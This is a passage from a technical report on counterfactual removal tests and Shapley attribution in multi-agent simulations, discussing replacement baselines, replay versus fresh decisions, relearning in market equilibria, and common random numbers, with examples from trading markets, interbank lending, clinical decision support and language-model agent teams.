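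Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two players. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they used 50 games that one team failed to win. In at least half of the six-card games, where the team's players take 12 actions, the modified definition wrongly counted two or more actions as parts of causes when the player's information would have changed, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. Correcting all the errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112% in the worst games, depending on how they calculated responsibility.

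This approach reflects how agents make decisions more closely, but it requires a lot of computation. Triantafyllou and colleagues searched all the alternative actions and limited each cause and its contingency to four actions in total. Even with that limit, a single draw with five cards produced 19 combinations of cause and contingency. Tang and colleagues' simulated market, with about 270 actions, has over 200 million groups of four actions, before counting the alternatives to each action.

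### When single-agent scores are enough

A researcher who plans to remove only one agent needs only that agent's leave-one-out effect, however strongly the agents interact. To use leave-one-out effects to predict the result of removing several agents together, the researcher needs evidence that the combined effect is close to the sum of the individual effects.

The obvious check for dependence is whether the leave-one-out effects sum to v(N) − v(∅). It requires only one more setting than leave-one-out removal, but it can miss strong dependence. The riot of 101 people passes because each leave-one-out effect is 1, even though its members' effects depend on one another.

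A better check compares each agent's leave-one-out effect with its effect when it is the only agent present. The two are equal if agents' effects don't depend on one another. In the riot of 101 people, person 50 has a leave-one-out effect of 1 but does not riot when alone. In the two-agent market, A's leave-one-out effect is 4.07 and its effect alone is 0.33. This check takes about twice as many settings as leave-one-out removal. A market with a single trader may not work at all, and the difference is then of little use for understanding the full market.

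The most convincing evidence would come from removing groups of the size that the researcher or regulator might actually remove. The researcher predicts each group's effect by adding up its members' leave-one-out effects, then runs the simulation without the group and compares the result with the prediction. In the riot of 101 people, the prediction for any pair is 2, but removing a random pair lowers the cascade by 35 on average. Testing thirty random groups at 50 runs each would take 1,500 runs, which is feasible for many simulations. If the predictions are accurate enough for the decision, there is little reason to compute Shapley values or search for actual causes.

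Random groups can still miss a single pair of duplicates. Among 20 agents, a random pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being the duplicates. The researcher should therefore also remove, as a group, agents that share a rule or role, such as the two generalists in the office-work teams.

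## What takes the removed agent's place

A removal test always compares an agent with a replacement baseline, which is whatever stands in for the removed agent or action. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the result. In the two-agent market, A's gain drops to zero when it leaves and nobody takes its place, but there are other ways to remove a trader.

Suppose a trader has a gain of 0.1 in a market where the other traders' gains add up to 0.5. The loop gain is 0.6 and the variance is 1.56. If the researcher leaves the trader's place empty, the variance falls to 1.33, so the trader adds 0.23. If the researcher instead fills the place with an average trader from the wider population, whose gain is 0.3, the variance rises to 2.78, so by this comparison the trader subtracts 1.22. Both results are correct, because the trader adds to volatility by following prices but follows them less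 than the average trader does.

Other baselines give other answers for the same trader:

| What takes the trader's place | Loop gain | Variance | Effect of the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 1.33 | +0.23 |
| A trader running another model, with a gain of 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.43 | +0.13 |
| Nobody, but the other traders get its money | 0.625 | 1.64 | −0.08 |
| A trader who buys and sells at random | 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.44 |
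| An average trader, with a gain of 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.78 | −1.22 |

In the row on money, five traders start with equal capital, and each trader's gain is proportional to its capital. If one leaves, each of the other four has 25% more to trade with, and their combined gain rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The random trader doesn't react to prices, so its gain is zero, but its orders raise the variance of the outside noise from 1 to 1.5.

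### What each baseline holds constant

In this model, leaving the place empty has the same effect as filling it with an idle agent, because a trader who does nothing has a gain of zero. The two differ in richer simulations, where an idle bank still owes its debts and an idle coordinator still occupies a position that other agents report to. Some systems can't run with an empty place, and researchers often give these a score of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that this can confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

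Replacing an agent's actions with random ones keeps it active but removes its skill. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) define an agent's importance as the change in its team's reward when the agent acts at random. They studied teams that had learned by trial and error to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, play simulated football or steer particles to targets. Randomizing every combination of agents at every step would take too many runs, so they trained additional "masking agents" to choose whose actions to randomize at each step. These learn to randomize as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to its usual level. An agent counts as important at a given step if the masking agents rarely randomize its actions there.

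This is a sensible measure for a football team, where random play fairly represents having no skill. It is less suitable for amplification, for two reasons. The training penalizes any change in reward, up or down, so the score doesn't show whether an important agent helps or harms. Random trades also add volatility themselves. For the trader with a gain of 0.1, random trades that add more than 0.17 to the noise variance make the original trader appear to reduce volatility.

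Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three substitutes for an excluded agent: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of another agent in the coalition. Copying is the closest to standard practice in explaining machine-learning models, where researchers replace a missing input with a value from other data. In the two-agent market, replacing A with a trader that copied B would give a loop gain of 0.8 and a variance of 2.78. A's effect on the variance would then be about 2.5, compared with 4.07 if A's place were left empty.

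A subtler option is to let the agent decide again under its own unchanged rule. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this baseline to find the step at which a single language-model agent went wrong, for example by issuing a refund it should have refused. The method returns to one step, draws a new action from the same model and continues the run from there. This shows how much the outcome depended on the agent's particular choice, but does not measure the agent's general tendency. Suppose a trader sells in 90% of price falls, and its sale deepens a crash by 2 percentage points compared with holding. A new draw produces the same sale nine times out of ten, so the average effect is 0.2 points, and it would be zero for a trader that always sells.

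Using an average agent as the baseline measures how much the removed agent differs from its peers. In the market of ten identical agents, each with a gain of 0.09, replacing any of them with the average agent changes nothing, so all ten get an effect of zero even though the market's variance is 5.26. This baseline can identify an unusually aggressive trader, but it can't show how much a whole class of similar traders amplifies a crash.

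Redistribution is often the most realistic baseline for money. When a fund closes, its investors usually put their savings somewhere else, and Scholl and colleagues' market ecology builds this in by fixing total wealth. The result then depends on who receives the money. In the table above, the trader's effect is negative because its gain is slightly below the average gain of the four traders who share its capital.

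### Are the safe actions neutral?

Tang and colleagues replace actions with what they call safe ones, using the same substitute for every agent at every step within a simulation. In the market, the agent holds its portfolio and places no orders. In the economy, it works and consumes at a fixed rate of 0.8. On the social network, it neither posts nor reacts to posts. Tang and colleagues describe holding as neutral and low-risk, and say that the economic substitute preserves basic activity without creating artificial shocks.

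Holding is a reasonable substitute for a single trade. It is harder to defend when many agents hold at once, because each buyer who holds leaves sellers with fewer people to sell to. Suppose ten buyers each offer to buy 100 shares, at prices from $99.90 down to $99.00 in steps of 10 cents. A sale of 500 shares takes the price from $100 to $99.50. If every other buyer holds, starting with the highest bidder, the same sale takes the price to $99.00, which is twice the drop.

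Replacing removed actions with holds affects Shapley values because a random coalition contains, on average, only half of the original actions. Many of the markets that determine a seller's score are therefore much thinner than the one that crashed. When every action is a hold, nobody trades, so the scores divide up the difference between a volatile market and one with no trading. A calm market with normal trading might be a more informative reference.

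The economic substitute has a different weakness, which is that it can make an agent's spending jump suddenly. Its consumption rate of 0.8 falls in the highest of the four ranges Tang and colleagues use to classify behaviour, so a single safe action is a burst of spending for an agent that usually consumes 30% of its money. In a random coalition, an agent's actions are also a mixture of its own and safe ones. It switches between the two in a third of its steps on average, or about 11 times in a 34-step run. Each switch can raise the measured risk, although switches by different agents partly cancel out.

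The choice of 0.8 also determines which agents can get a nonzero score. An agent that already works and consumes at this rate scores zero, however its spending affects prices, because the substitute is identical to the original. A researcher could check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with rates of 0.6 and 0.7.

Silence has the clearest meaning of the three. Agents' beliefs in this simulation change only when they react to a post or receive reactions to their own, so if everyone is silent, beliefs stay where they started. The scores then divide up the polarization that has developed since the start of the run. But a silent agent still affects authors' beliefs, because its views of their posts count. An author's belief grows stronger in proportion to likes minus dislikes, divided by views. Five likes from five readers strengthen it twice as much as five likes from ten readers,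 five of whom stay silent.

### Charging the lender or splitting the charge

In banking, the baseline determines whether a loan's risk is attributed to the lender or the borrower. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) extends the Shapley method of Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis to banks that lend to one another. As in the simulations of Chinese banks, one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent to it. The outcome measure is the average loss to the banks' other creditors, such as depositors, in the worst 1% of cases.

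Drehmann and Tarashev compared two methods. Both give Shapley values, and both divide up the same total, but they treat an excluded bank differently.

In the contribution method, the remaining banks replace their loans to the excluded bank with a risk-free asset and their borrowing from it with borrowing from outside the system. The simulation then recalculates which banks fail. Excluding a bank therefore removes all the risk it creates, including the risk it passes on to others. The extra risk from a loan exists only when the lender and the borrower are both present, so Shapley attribution splits it equally between them.

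In the participation method, excluding a bank removes only the losses of its own creditors. Losses at other banks stay as they were in the full system, even if the excluded bank's failure caused them. If a borrower fails and brings down its lender, the method attributes the losses of the lender's depositors to the lender and none of them to the borrower.

A simple example has nine banks of equal size. One central bank borrows from four of the others, and the remaining four have no links. These loans raise the system's risk from 4.01% to 4.95% of what all the banks owe to creditors outside the system. The shares are as follows, in the same units:

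| Method | Central borrower | Each lender | Each unlinked bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Participation | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The central bank is clearly the most important in the system when measured by contribution, but it ranks slightly below the banks that lent to it when measured by participation. The difference is most extreme when the central bank only passes money between other banks and has no depositors. Its share is then 0.22 by contribution but zero by participation, because it has no outside creditors to lose money.

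The annex examines a third method, the mechanical method, from a study of Canadian banks by Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi. It redefines the worst 1% of cases for each group of banks but keeps each bank's losses from the full system. It needs only one simulated distribution of losses, while the contribution method needs one for every possible group. But because it reuses those losses, a bank that failed only because of another bank still fails when the other bank is absent. In the nine-bank example, the mechanical method gives the central borrower 0.62 and each lender 0.64, almost the same as participation. When the central bank both borrows and lends, the shares differ from the contribution method's by a third on average.

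Drehmann and Tarashev then applied the two main methods to 20 large international banks, using balance sheets from the end of 2009. Banks don't publish how much they lend to each other bank, so the paper estimated these links. One version spread each bank's lending as evenly as possible, and another concentrated it in a few large loans. With concentrated lending, a bank that was a major source of contagion, labelled E, had a share of 0.27 by contribution and 0.20 by participation. A bank that was vulnerable as a lender, labelled R, had a share of 0.13 by contribution and 0.19 by participation.

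The rankings were fairly similar, with the same bank at the top, so the choice of method might not matter to a regulator who only wanted a list of the most important banks. It would matter more for setting charges, since bank R's charge would be almost 50% higher under one method. The estimated links between banks can matter even more than the method. For example, one bank's share by contribution was 0.15 with even lending and 0.25 with concentrated lending.

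The contribution method is better than the other two for identifying who creates risk. But its baseline assumes that banks can always replace an excluded lender with outside money. In a panic they may be unable to, and the method would then understate the importance of a bank that matters mainly because others rely on it for funding.

### Removing, replacing and improving an agent

Lu and colleagues' tests of language-model teams show how much the baseline matters when everything else stays the same. They removed agents, switched agents from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B, or rewrote agents' instructions with an automatic optimizer, then calculated Shapley values for each kind of change.

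Removing an agent raised the success rate in only 7 of 80 cases. Changing its model raised success in 46% of cases, and rewriting its instructions did so in 61%. The agents that mattered most also depended on the type of change. In every team with a coordinator, removing the coordinator did the most harm (Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34), but switching it to the other of the two models made little difference (−0.04 to +0.03).

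The Coder in the programming teams shows a similar contrast. In teams without a coordinator, removing the Coder gave Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64, by far the largest in magnitude among the workers. Rewriting its instructions gained only 0.02 to 0.03. An agent can be indispensable and already be doing its job about as well as it can, so ranking agents by removal is a poor way to find where improvement is possible.

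When a different model replaces the removed agent, the results can depend on which model is chosen. In a separate experiment with crafting teams, Lu and colleagues tried five substitute models of different sizes. The ranking of agents varied with the substitute, especially near the bottom. The smallest model produced almost no useful actions, so using it was much the same as removing the agent. Among three larger models from one family, size made little difference to the team's success.

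The effect can also change direction. In a team that gives medical advice, giving three agents a different model raised a score for ethical reasoning by 4 percentage points, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. Someone who had tested only removal might have concluded that the team should not be changed.

### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Rerunning a team without each agent is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to predict the result instead. For every combination of agents in the crafting game, this cost Lu and colleagues about $27, compared with $705 for real removals. The predictions for individual crafting tasks were often wrong. The predicted success rates of whole coalitions were also inaccurate, in ways that varied by task.

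For office-work teams whose members worked independently, the predictions ranked the coalitions almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. But the predicted success rates were less accurate than using the true average for every coalition. For research teams whose members worked independently, even the predicted ranking was mostly reversed, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.77. The models predicted success rates of 20% to 50% for coalitions that nearly always failed.

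The predictions were best for programming teams whose members worked independently, because the models could infer that a team without a Coder would write no code. When the agents communicated, the models often predicted that teams without a Coder would succeed. Imagined removal therefore worked best when the answer was obvious from the agents' job descriptions, and a crash that emerges from many traders' reactions is a much harder case.

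GPT-5.4's predictions were no better overall than those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues also tried giving the model a detailed scoring guide, asking it to revise its answer, and taking a majority vote of three answers, but none of these helped consistently. Newer models may predict better, but researchers should check their predictions against some real removals before relying on them.

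### Testing a conclusion against several baselines

One might conclude from all this that removal tests can show whatever the researcher wants. That would be too pessimistic, because each baseline answers a legitimate question:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| What if a regulator suspended this trader and nobody replaced it? | Empty place |
| What if the trader stayed in the market but stopped trading? | Idle action |
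| How much does the team depend on this agent's skill? | Random action |
| Did the outcome depend on one unlucky decision? | New draw from the agent's own rule |
| Does this trader add more volatility than its peers? | Average agent |
| Should the firm run this agent on another model? | Other model in the same role |
| What if the fund closed and its clients moved their money? | Redistribution |

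The defence works only if the researcher states the baseline. "The trader added 0.23 to the variance" is incomplete without a phrase such as "compared with an empty place", which makes the claim definite enough for others to check. Ideally the researcher also chooses the baseline before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to settle on the one that gives the most striking answer.

To support a broader conclusion, such as that market makers drove a crash, the researcher should repeat the test with every baseline that a reasonable critic might propose. This is feasible for leave-one-out removal. Testing 20 agents against four baselines takes 81 settings, compared with 21 for one baseline, or 4,050 runs at 50 runs per setting.

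The sign of each effect is the first thing to compare. If a class of traders deepens the crash compared with an empty place, an idle class and a redistribution of its money, the claim that it amplifies the crash is fairly secure. If the sign differs between substitutes, the researcher can look for the point where it changes. For the trader with a gain of 0.1, any substitute with a gain between −1.1 and 0.1 makes the market calmer. Below −1.1, the substitute overcorrects so strongly that it makes the market more volatile instead. This range is more useful than a list of results because readers can decide whether a realistic substitute would fall within it.

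Rankings also vary by chance, so they need a further check. In Lu and colleagues' crafting game, repeating the same removals gave a rank correlation of only about 0.8. So a correlation of 0.3 between two baselines would be evidence that the baseline matters, but 0.8 would not.

Chen and colleagues' ranking of agents by importance passed this kind of test. They first randomized the highest-ranked agent's action at each step, which changed the team's reward by 11% to 118% more than when they used any of three other ranking methods. Their definition of importance uses the same random actions, so this result was to be expected. They then added noise to what the highest-ranked agent observed and, separately, replaced some of its actions with ones from games in which the team had scored well. In all seven tasks, their ranking led to the largest loss of reward from the noise and the largest gain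 from the better actions.

Such a test only partly supports the Coder's importance. The programming teams did worse both when the Coder was missing and when it ran on the other model, which is good evidence that they depend on its ability. But better instructions barely helped the Coder, so the claim that it is the agent to improve is not well supported.

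## How the remaining agents respond

After choosing what takes a removed agent's place, the researcher has to decide what the other agents do in the altered run. There are three possibilities:

- Replay: they repeat their recorded actions, whatever the new situation.
- Fresh decisions: they keep their rules but apply them to the new situation.
- Relearning: they change their rules to suit a market without the removed agent.

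Amplification by definition comes from agents reacting to one another. Replay holds those reactions fixed, so it leaves out much of what the test is supposed to measure.

### A single shock with A and B

Suppose the price in the two-agent market equals its fundamental value until a piece of news opens a gap of 1, and no more news arrives. At each step, A passes on 0.5 of the gap and B passes on 0.4, so the gap is 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. B's trades contribute 0.4 in the first step and 0.36 (0.4 of 0.9) in the second.

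If the researcher removes A and lets B decide afresh, the gap is 0.4 after one step and, because B passes on 0.4 of that, 0.16 after two. If the researcher instead replays B's original trades, B still contributes 0.36 in the second step, as though the gap after the first step were still 0.9. A's measured effect after two steps is therefore 0.65 with fresh decisions and 0.45 with replay.

The difference of 0.20 is B's reaction to A. A's first trade added 0.5 to the gap, and B passed on 0.4 of that. Replay removes A but keeps B's reaction to it, and so credits the reaction to B. The two methods drift further apart as time passes:

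| Steps after the shock | Gap with A and B | Gap without A, B replayed | Gap without A, B decides afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |

With runaway feedback, replay can miss the most important result, which is that removing one agent makes the system stable. In the market where three trend followers have gains of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, removing the one with the largest gain makes the market stable. But in a replay, the other two repeat their ever larger trades from the original run. Ten steps after a shock of 1, the gap in the replay is 4.8 and still rising, compared with 9.3 in the original run and 0.01 if the two decide afresh.

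Replay underestimates the effect even more when the researcher removes a single trade. Removing A's first trade reduces the gap after two steps from 0.81 to 0.36 if both agents then make new decisions. With replay the gap stays at 0.81, so the trade appears to have had no lasting effect. In this model a gap persists only because the agents' later trades carry it from one step to the next, and replay makes the agents repeat those trades.

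Replaying recorded trades also changes the Shapley values. With continual news, replaying B's trades without A gives a variance of 1.84 instead of 1.19, and replaying A's without B gives 2.32 instead of 1.33. The Shapley values become 2.37 for A and 1.89 for B, instead of 2.20 and 2.06. They still add up to 4.26, so the researcher can't tell from the total that the agents' reactions have been left out.

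### Replay in simulations of language-model agents

Tang and colleagues calculate their Shapley scores by replaying the actions they keep while the simulation's state evolves under its usual rules. Those rules show which kinds of feedback remain.

In the social network, liking a post moves an agent's belief towards the belief in the post, and disliking it moves the agent's belief away. Replay preserves this feedback, although the size and direction of a replayed like's effect can change because both beliefs may differ from the original run. The simulation also makes agents with more extreme beliefs post and react more often, which can polarize the network further. Replay removes this second feedback, because an agent whose belief is now moderate still posts as often as it did when its belief was extreme.

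In the market, an agent that sells an index sells all its shares in it. If the researcher replaces an earlier purchase with a hold, the agent has fewer shares, or none, to sell in the replay, so the purchase's score includes some of the later sale's effect. But if one trader's sale frightens nine others into selling, those nine still sell in the replay when the first sale is removed. Their scores therefore include the effect of a panic that the first trader started.

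These scores can show whose actions moved the risk measure, given everything else that happened, but not how the event would have unfolded if an agent had been absent and the others had noticed. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that a small subset of agents drives extreme events therefore applies to the actions that moved the measure, and is little evidence of who provoked them. Their leave-one-out comparison has the same limitation because it uses the same reruns.

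Replay keeps the recorded event fixed, which suits an investigator who wants to know which trades moved the price in a particular crash. Language-model agents make partly random choices, so if they decided again, the crash might not happen even with every agent present.

Replay also takes far less compute. If a language model had to remake every retained decision, the 270,000 reruns for one market event would take about 36 million decisions.

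A sensible compromise is to use replay to find the agents with the highest scores, then remove each of them in a smaller number of runs where the remaining agents make new decisions. Fifty such runs without one of the ten traders would take only about 12,000 decisions.

### Market replay and interactive simulation

Investment firms face the same choice when they test a trading strategy. They mostly use market replay, which feeds the strategy the recorded orders of a past trading day. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compared replay with an interactive simulation, where the other traders are agents that respond to the market. In both, an extra trader placed one large order, and the researchers measured how far the price moved from its path without that order.

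The replay used 86,615 events from an hour of real orders for one stock. In 100 runs, the extra trader bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price, and in another 100 it sold on the same scale. A simulated exchange still matched the orders, so the large order used up some of the recorded offers and the price jumped. The price then drifted back towards its original path because the replayed orders arrived at their original prices. It returned fully after the sales but less completely after the purchases.

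The interactive market had 100 agents that placed partly random orders based on their estimates of the stock's value. After the extra trader bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price, the price settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues suggest this was partly because trading with the extra trader changed how many shares some agents held, which changed what they would pay for the next one. Some agents also accept the current price if it is close enough to the one they want, so a change in price alters what they do.

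The two markets and the sizes of the orders also differed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the agents' responses. A researcher could isolate it by recording the orders in the interactive market and replaying those. Balch and colleagues did not conclude that either method is better, since nobody can rerun a real market without a given order. But they note that a lasting effect agrees better with existing models of how large orders move prices. If those models are right, replay understates how long a removed trader's influence would have lasted.

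### Effects through agents and through the environment

A researcher can also run a removal test both ways and report the difference, which is 0.20 for A after two steps. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed version of this idea. It splits the effect of changing one action into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment.

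Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. In one run, the clinician accepted the recommendation at step 10 and the treatment eventually failed. With a different choice at step 10, it would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The method compares three runs:

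| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original | As recorded | 0% |
| Mixed | Original | Copied from the changed run | 37% |
| Changed | New | Both decide afresh | 82% |

The rise from 0% to 37% is the total agent-specific effect, which is what the new later actions achieve without the new treatment at step 10. The further rise to 82% comes from the different state that the new treatment leaves the patient in. In symbols, if Y is the expected outcome,

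Y(changed) − Y(recorded) = [Y(mixed) − Y(recorded)] + [Y(changed) − Y(mixed)].

This always holds, because Y(mixed) cancels out. If the environment's part is instead measured by a replay with the new treatment at step 10 and all later actions as recorded, it and the agent-specific effect generally don't add up to the total, because new actions can work differently on a patient in a different state.

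Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agent-specific effect between the clinician and the AI by letting one of them take the new actions while the other repeats the recorded ones, and then calculating Shapley values. In the example, the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, the clinician's own later responses for 19.1%, and the patient's state for 54.4%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might be held responsible for only the remaining 73.5% of the effect.

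They also simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 single changes that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95%. The Shapley values, which do add up, changed sensibly as the clinician came to trust the AI more, and the clinician's share fell to zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

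In another experiment, a language model planner told two simulated couriers which objects to collect and where to take them. When the researchers forced one courier to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent it to a different destination. The method attributed the whole agent-specific effect to that courier and none to the planner, because the planner can't act on the environment directly. This is a serious limitation for studying panics, since an agent that spreads alarm among traders without trading itself would get a score of zero.

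The method also takes a lot of computing time, because the agents have to make their decisions again in every sampled run. In the courier experiment, the language model took up more than 90% of each run's computing time.

### Traders who learn new rules

Even fresh decisions assume that the remaining agents keep their old rules. This is reasonable if a regulator suspends a trading algorithm for an afternoon, but much less so if it bans the algorithm permanently. After A leaves the two-agent market, B might follow prices less, because A no longer creates trends worth following. Or B might follow them more, because it takes over A's business:

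| B's gain after A leaves | Gap after two steps | A's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 (unchanged) | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

If B's gain rises above 0.9, removing A makes the market less stable in the long run, even though it calms the market at first.

Researchers can study relearning by comparing equilibria, in which no trader could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah, Wright and Wellman, 2017) compares equilibria in simulated markets with and without a market maker. Each market had 25 or 66 investors, who chose among 13 trading strategies. The strategies differed mainly in the investor's margin, which is how far below its own valuation it offers to buy or how far above it offers to sell. The market maker chose the spread between its buying and selling prices.

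The results for one market with 25 investors, each with only about two chances to trade, show how much everyone's behaviour can change. Ranges cover the different equilibria that Wah and colleagues found:

| Market makers | Investors' typical margin | Market maker's spread | Investors' total gains | Market makers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | none | 5,616 | none |
| 1 | 117–188 | 512 | 5,701–5,797 | 852–961 |
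| 2 | 47–52 | 64–128 | 6,549–6,946 | 196–568 |
| 4 | 63 | 128 | 6,664 | 452 |

Investors demand smaller margins when a market maker is present, because its standing offers protect them from trading at bad prices with investors who arrive later. If the only market maker were removed, investors would eventually demand margins two to three times as large. A short-run test would miss this because it would hold their margins at the old level.

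The change is even larger if one of two market makers leaves. The other keeps its narrow spread in the short run, but in the long run it widens the spread at least fourfold because it no longer has a competitor, and the investors' gains fall by about 750 to 1,250. A test that keeps the remaining agents' rules unchanged would probably understate the departing market maker's importance.

Across 30 simulated markets, a single market maker raised the total gains from trade, including its own profit, with small exceptions in four markets. The effect on investors alone was less consistent. In one market with 66 investors, it ranged from a loss of 1,461 to a gain of 2,347, depending on which equilibria Wah and colleagues compared. A long-run removal test may therefore not have a single answer, even with unlimited computing time. These figures measure gains from trade, so they are only indirect evidence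 about volatility.

Finding the equilibria takes a lot of computation. With 25 investors and 13 strategies, there are about 1.9 billion possible combinations. Wah and colleagues approximated each such market with a five-investor game and simulated only some of the combinations, running each one at least 20,000 times. They acknowledge that they may have missed some equilibria and that investors might behave differently if they had more strategies.

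### How much the answer depends on the traders' rules

A related series of studies tested removing a latency arbitrageur, a very fast trader that profits when prices on two exchanges differ and slower traders haven't yet seen the change. In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, Wah and Wellman (2016) found that the arbitrageur reduces total gains from trade and makes trading harder in equilibrium.

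In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from its published description. In a setting where price information reached ordinary traders 400 time steps late, the traders' gains in the original study were 10,438 without the arbitrageur and 6,130 with it. In the rebuilt model, they were 12,011 and 12,007. The arbitrageur reduced ordinary traders' gains by 4,308 in the original study but by only about 5 in the rebuilt model.

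The direction of the effect on total gains, including the arbitrageur's profit, was more stable. Total gains were lower with the arbitrageur in 12 of 13 settings in the original model and in 11 of 13 in the rebuilt one. But Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had to guess some details, such as which prices a trader looks at before deciding to accept an offer. They also reused the strategies from the original equilibria without checking that these were still the best choices in the rebuilt model. Part of the difference might disappear if the traders could relearn their strategies.

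Different learning rules can even reverse the conclusion. *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* (Duffin and Cartlidge, 2018) extended an earlier version of the model with a somewhat more intelligent strategy for the ordinary traders. With these traders, the market benefited from the arbitrageur.

Short-run and long-run tests are most likely to disagree when the other agents have adapted to the removed agent or when a rival could take over its role. The tests should agree when the other agents can't change their rules, as in a simulation of language-model agents where nobody retrains the models or rewrites their instructions and the agents learn nothing from one run to the next. In a real market, the firms running the agents would probably retrain them and rewrite their instructions if a ban made the old strategies unprofitable.

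A researcher who has found the equilibria with and without an agent can separate the two effects by also simulating the market with the agent removed and the others keeping their old strategies. The change from the original equilibrium to this market is the short-run effect of removal, and the change from this market to the new equilibrium is the effect of relearning. If the two have opposite signs, a trial suspension could look successful even though a permanent ban would do harm.

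## Chance, order and history

Most simulations involve chance, so two runs of the same market can end differently even if the researcher changes nothing. Averaging over enough runs solves this problem but takes a lot of computing time. A faster method is to start the runs with and without the agent from the same seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. Only the removal should then make the runs differ. In many simulations, however, they also differ for a reason unrelated to what the removed agent did.

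### How one missing agent shifts every later draw

A standard random number generator produces its numbers in a fixed order, and each one goes to whichever part of the program asks next. Suppose three noise traders take one number each per step, buy if it is above 0.5 and otherwise sell. The seed produces 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. These traders ignore prices and one another, so removing trader 1 should have no effect on the other two. But the numbers now go to different traders:

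| Trader | Orders with trader 1 present | Orders without trader 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell (0.2), buy (0.9) | none |
| 2 | Buy (0.7), sell (0.1) | Sell (0.2), sell (0.4) |
| 3 | Sell (0.4), buy (0.6) | Buy (0.7), buy (0.9) |

Two of the four remaining orders change, and a researcher comparing the runs would wrongly attribute this to trader 1.

Buffalo and colleagues describe the same problem in a simulated epidemic. If a vaccine protects one person, the program never draws that person's incubation time, and the next person gets the random number that would have been used for it. The program then contains a causal link from one person's infection to another's that the scientific model doesn't have.

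Averages over many seeds are still correct, because each run on its own is a valid sample. What the researcher loses is precision. If X and Y are the outcomes with and without the agent, the variance of their difference is

var(X − Y) = var X + var Y − 2cov(X, Y).

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be high in the same pairs of runs. It is zero for independent runs, so the noise from both runs adds up. If X and Y have the same variance σ² and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 2σ² × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2σ², a tenth of the 2σ² for independent runs. Fifty pairs are then as informative as 500 independent ones. Shifted draws can destroy this correlation. Buffalo and colleagues warn that shifted draws can even make the correlation negative, which makes sharing a seed worse than using different ones.

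### Giving each event its own draw

The remedy is common random numbers, which give each chance event the same random draw in both runs. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, built this into a program for simulating diseases. Each kind of decision, such as whether an agent catches an infection, has its own stream of random numbers. At every time step, the program moves each stream to a position that depends only on the seed and the step. Each agent then uses the number at its own place in the stream, so removing an agent leaves its number unused and the other agents' numbers unchanged. For events between two agents, the program combines a number from each.

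Buffalo and colleagues go further by calculating each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "trader 7, step 12, order size", instead of drawing it from a sequence. The order of events therefore doesn't affect the numbers. *CrashGym* (2026), a set of simulated market crashes, uses labels of this kind. The interactive market in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* uses a simpler safeguard and gives each background trader its own sequence. An extra draw by one trader then leaves the other traders' random numbers unchanged, but it still shifts that trader's own later numbers.

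The researcher has to decide which events count as the same in both runs, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can make this choice. Suppose a buyer's third trade of the day was with a seller who has now been removed, and the buyer trades with someone else instead. If the random draw is labelled as belonging to the buyer's third trade, it stays the same. If it is labelled by the pair of traders, the new pair needs a new draw. Either choice is coherent, but they can produce different outcomes for this buyer. The label also must not include anything that the removal could change, such as the current price, because the draws would then depend on the removal again.

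A researcher can check that the random draws are aligned between runs by using a placebo, a change that should have no effect. Buffalo and colleagues suggest a vaccine with zero efficacy. In a market simulation, the researcher can remove a trader that draws random numbers but never places an order. If any price differs between the two runs, the draws are misaligned. Matching prices are less conclusive, because a real removal changes the run in more ways than a placebo does.

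### How much computing time this saves

Klein and colleagues compared common random numbers with the usual method, which shares a seed but uses a single generator. They simulated three health programmes and calculated how many fewer runs they would need for the same precision:

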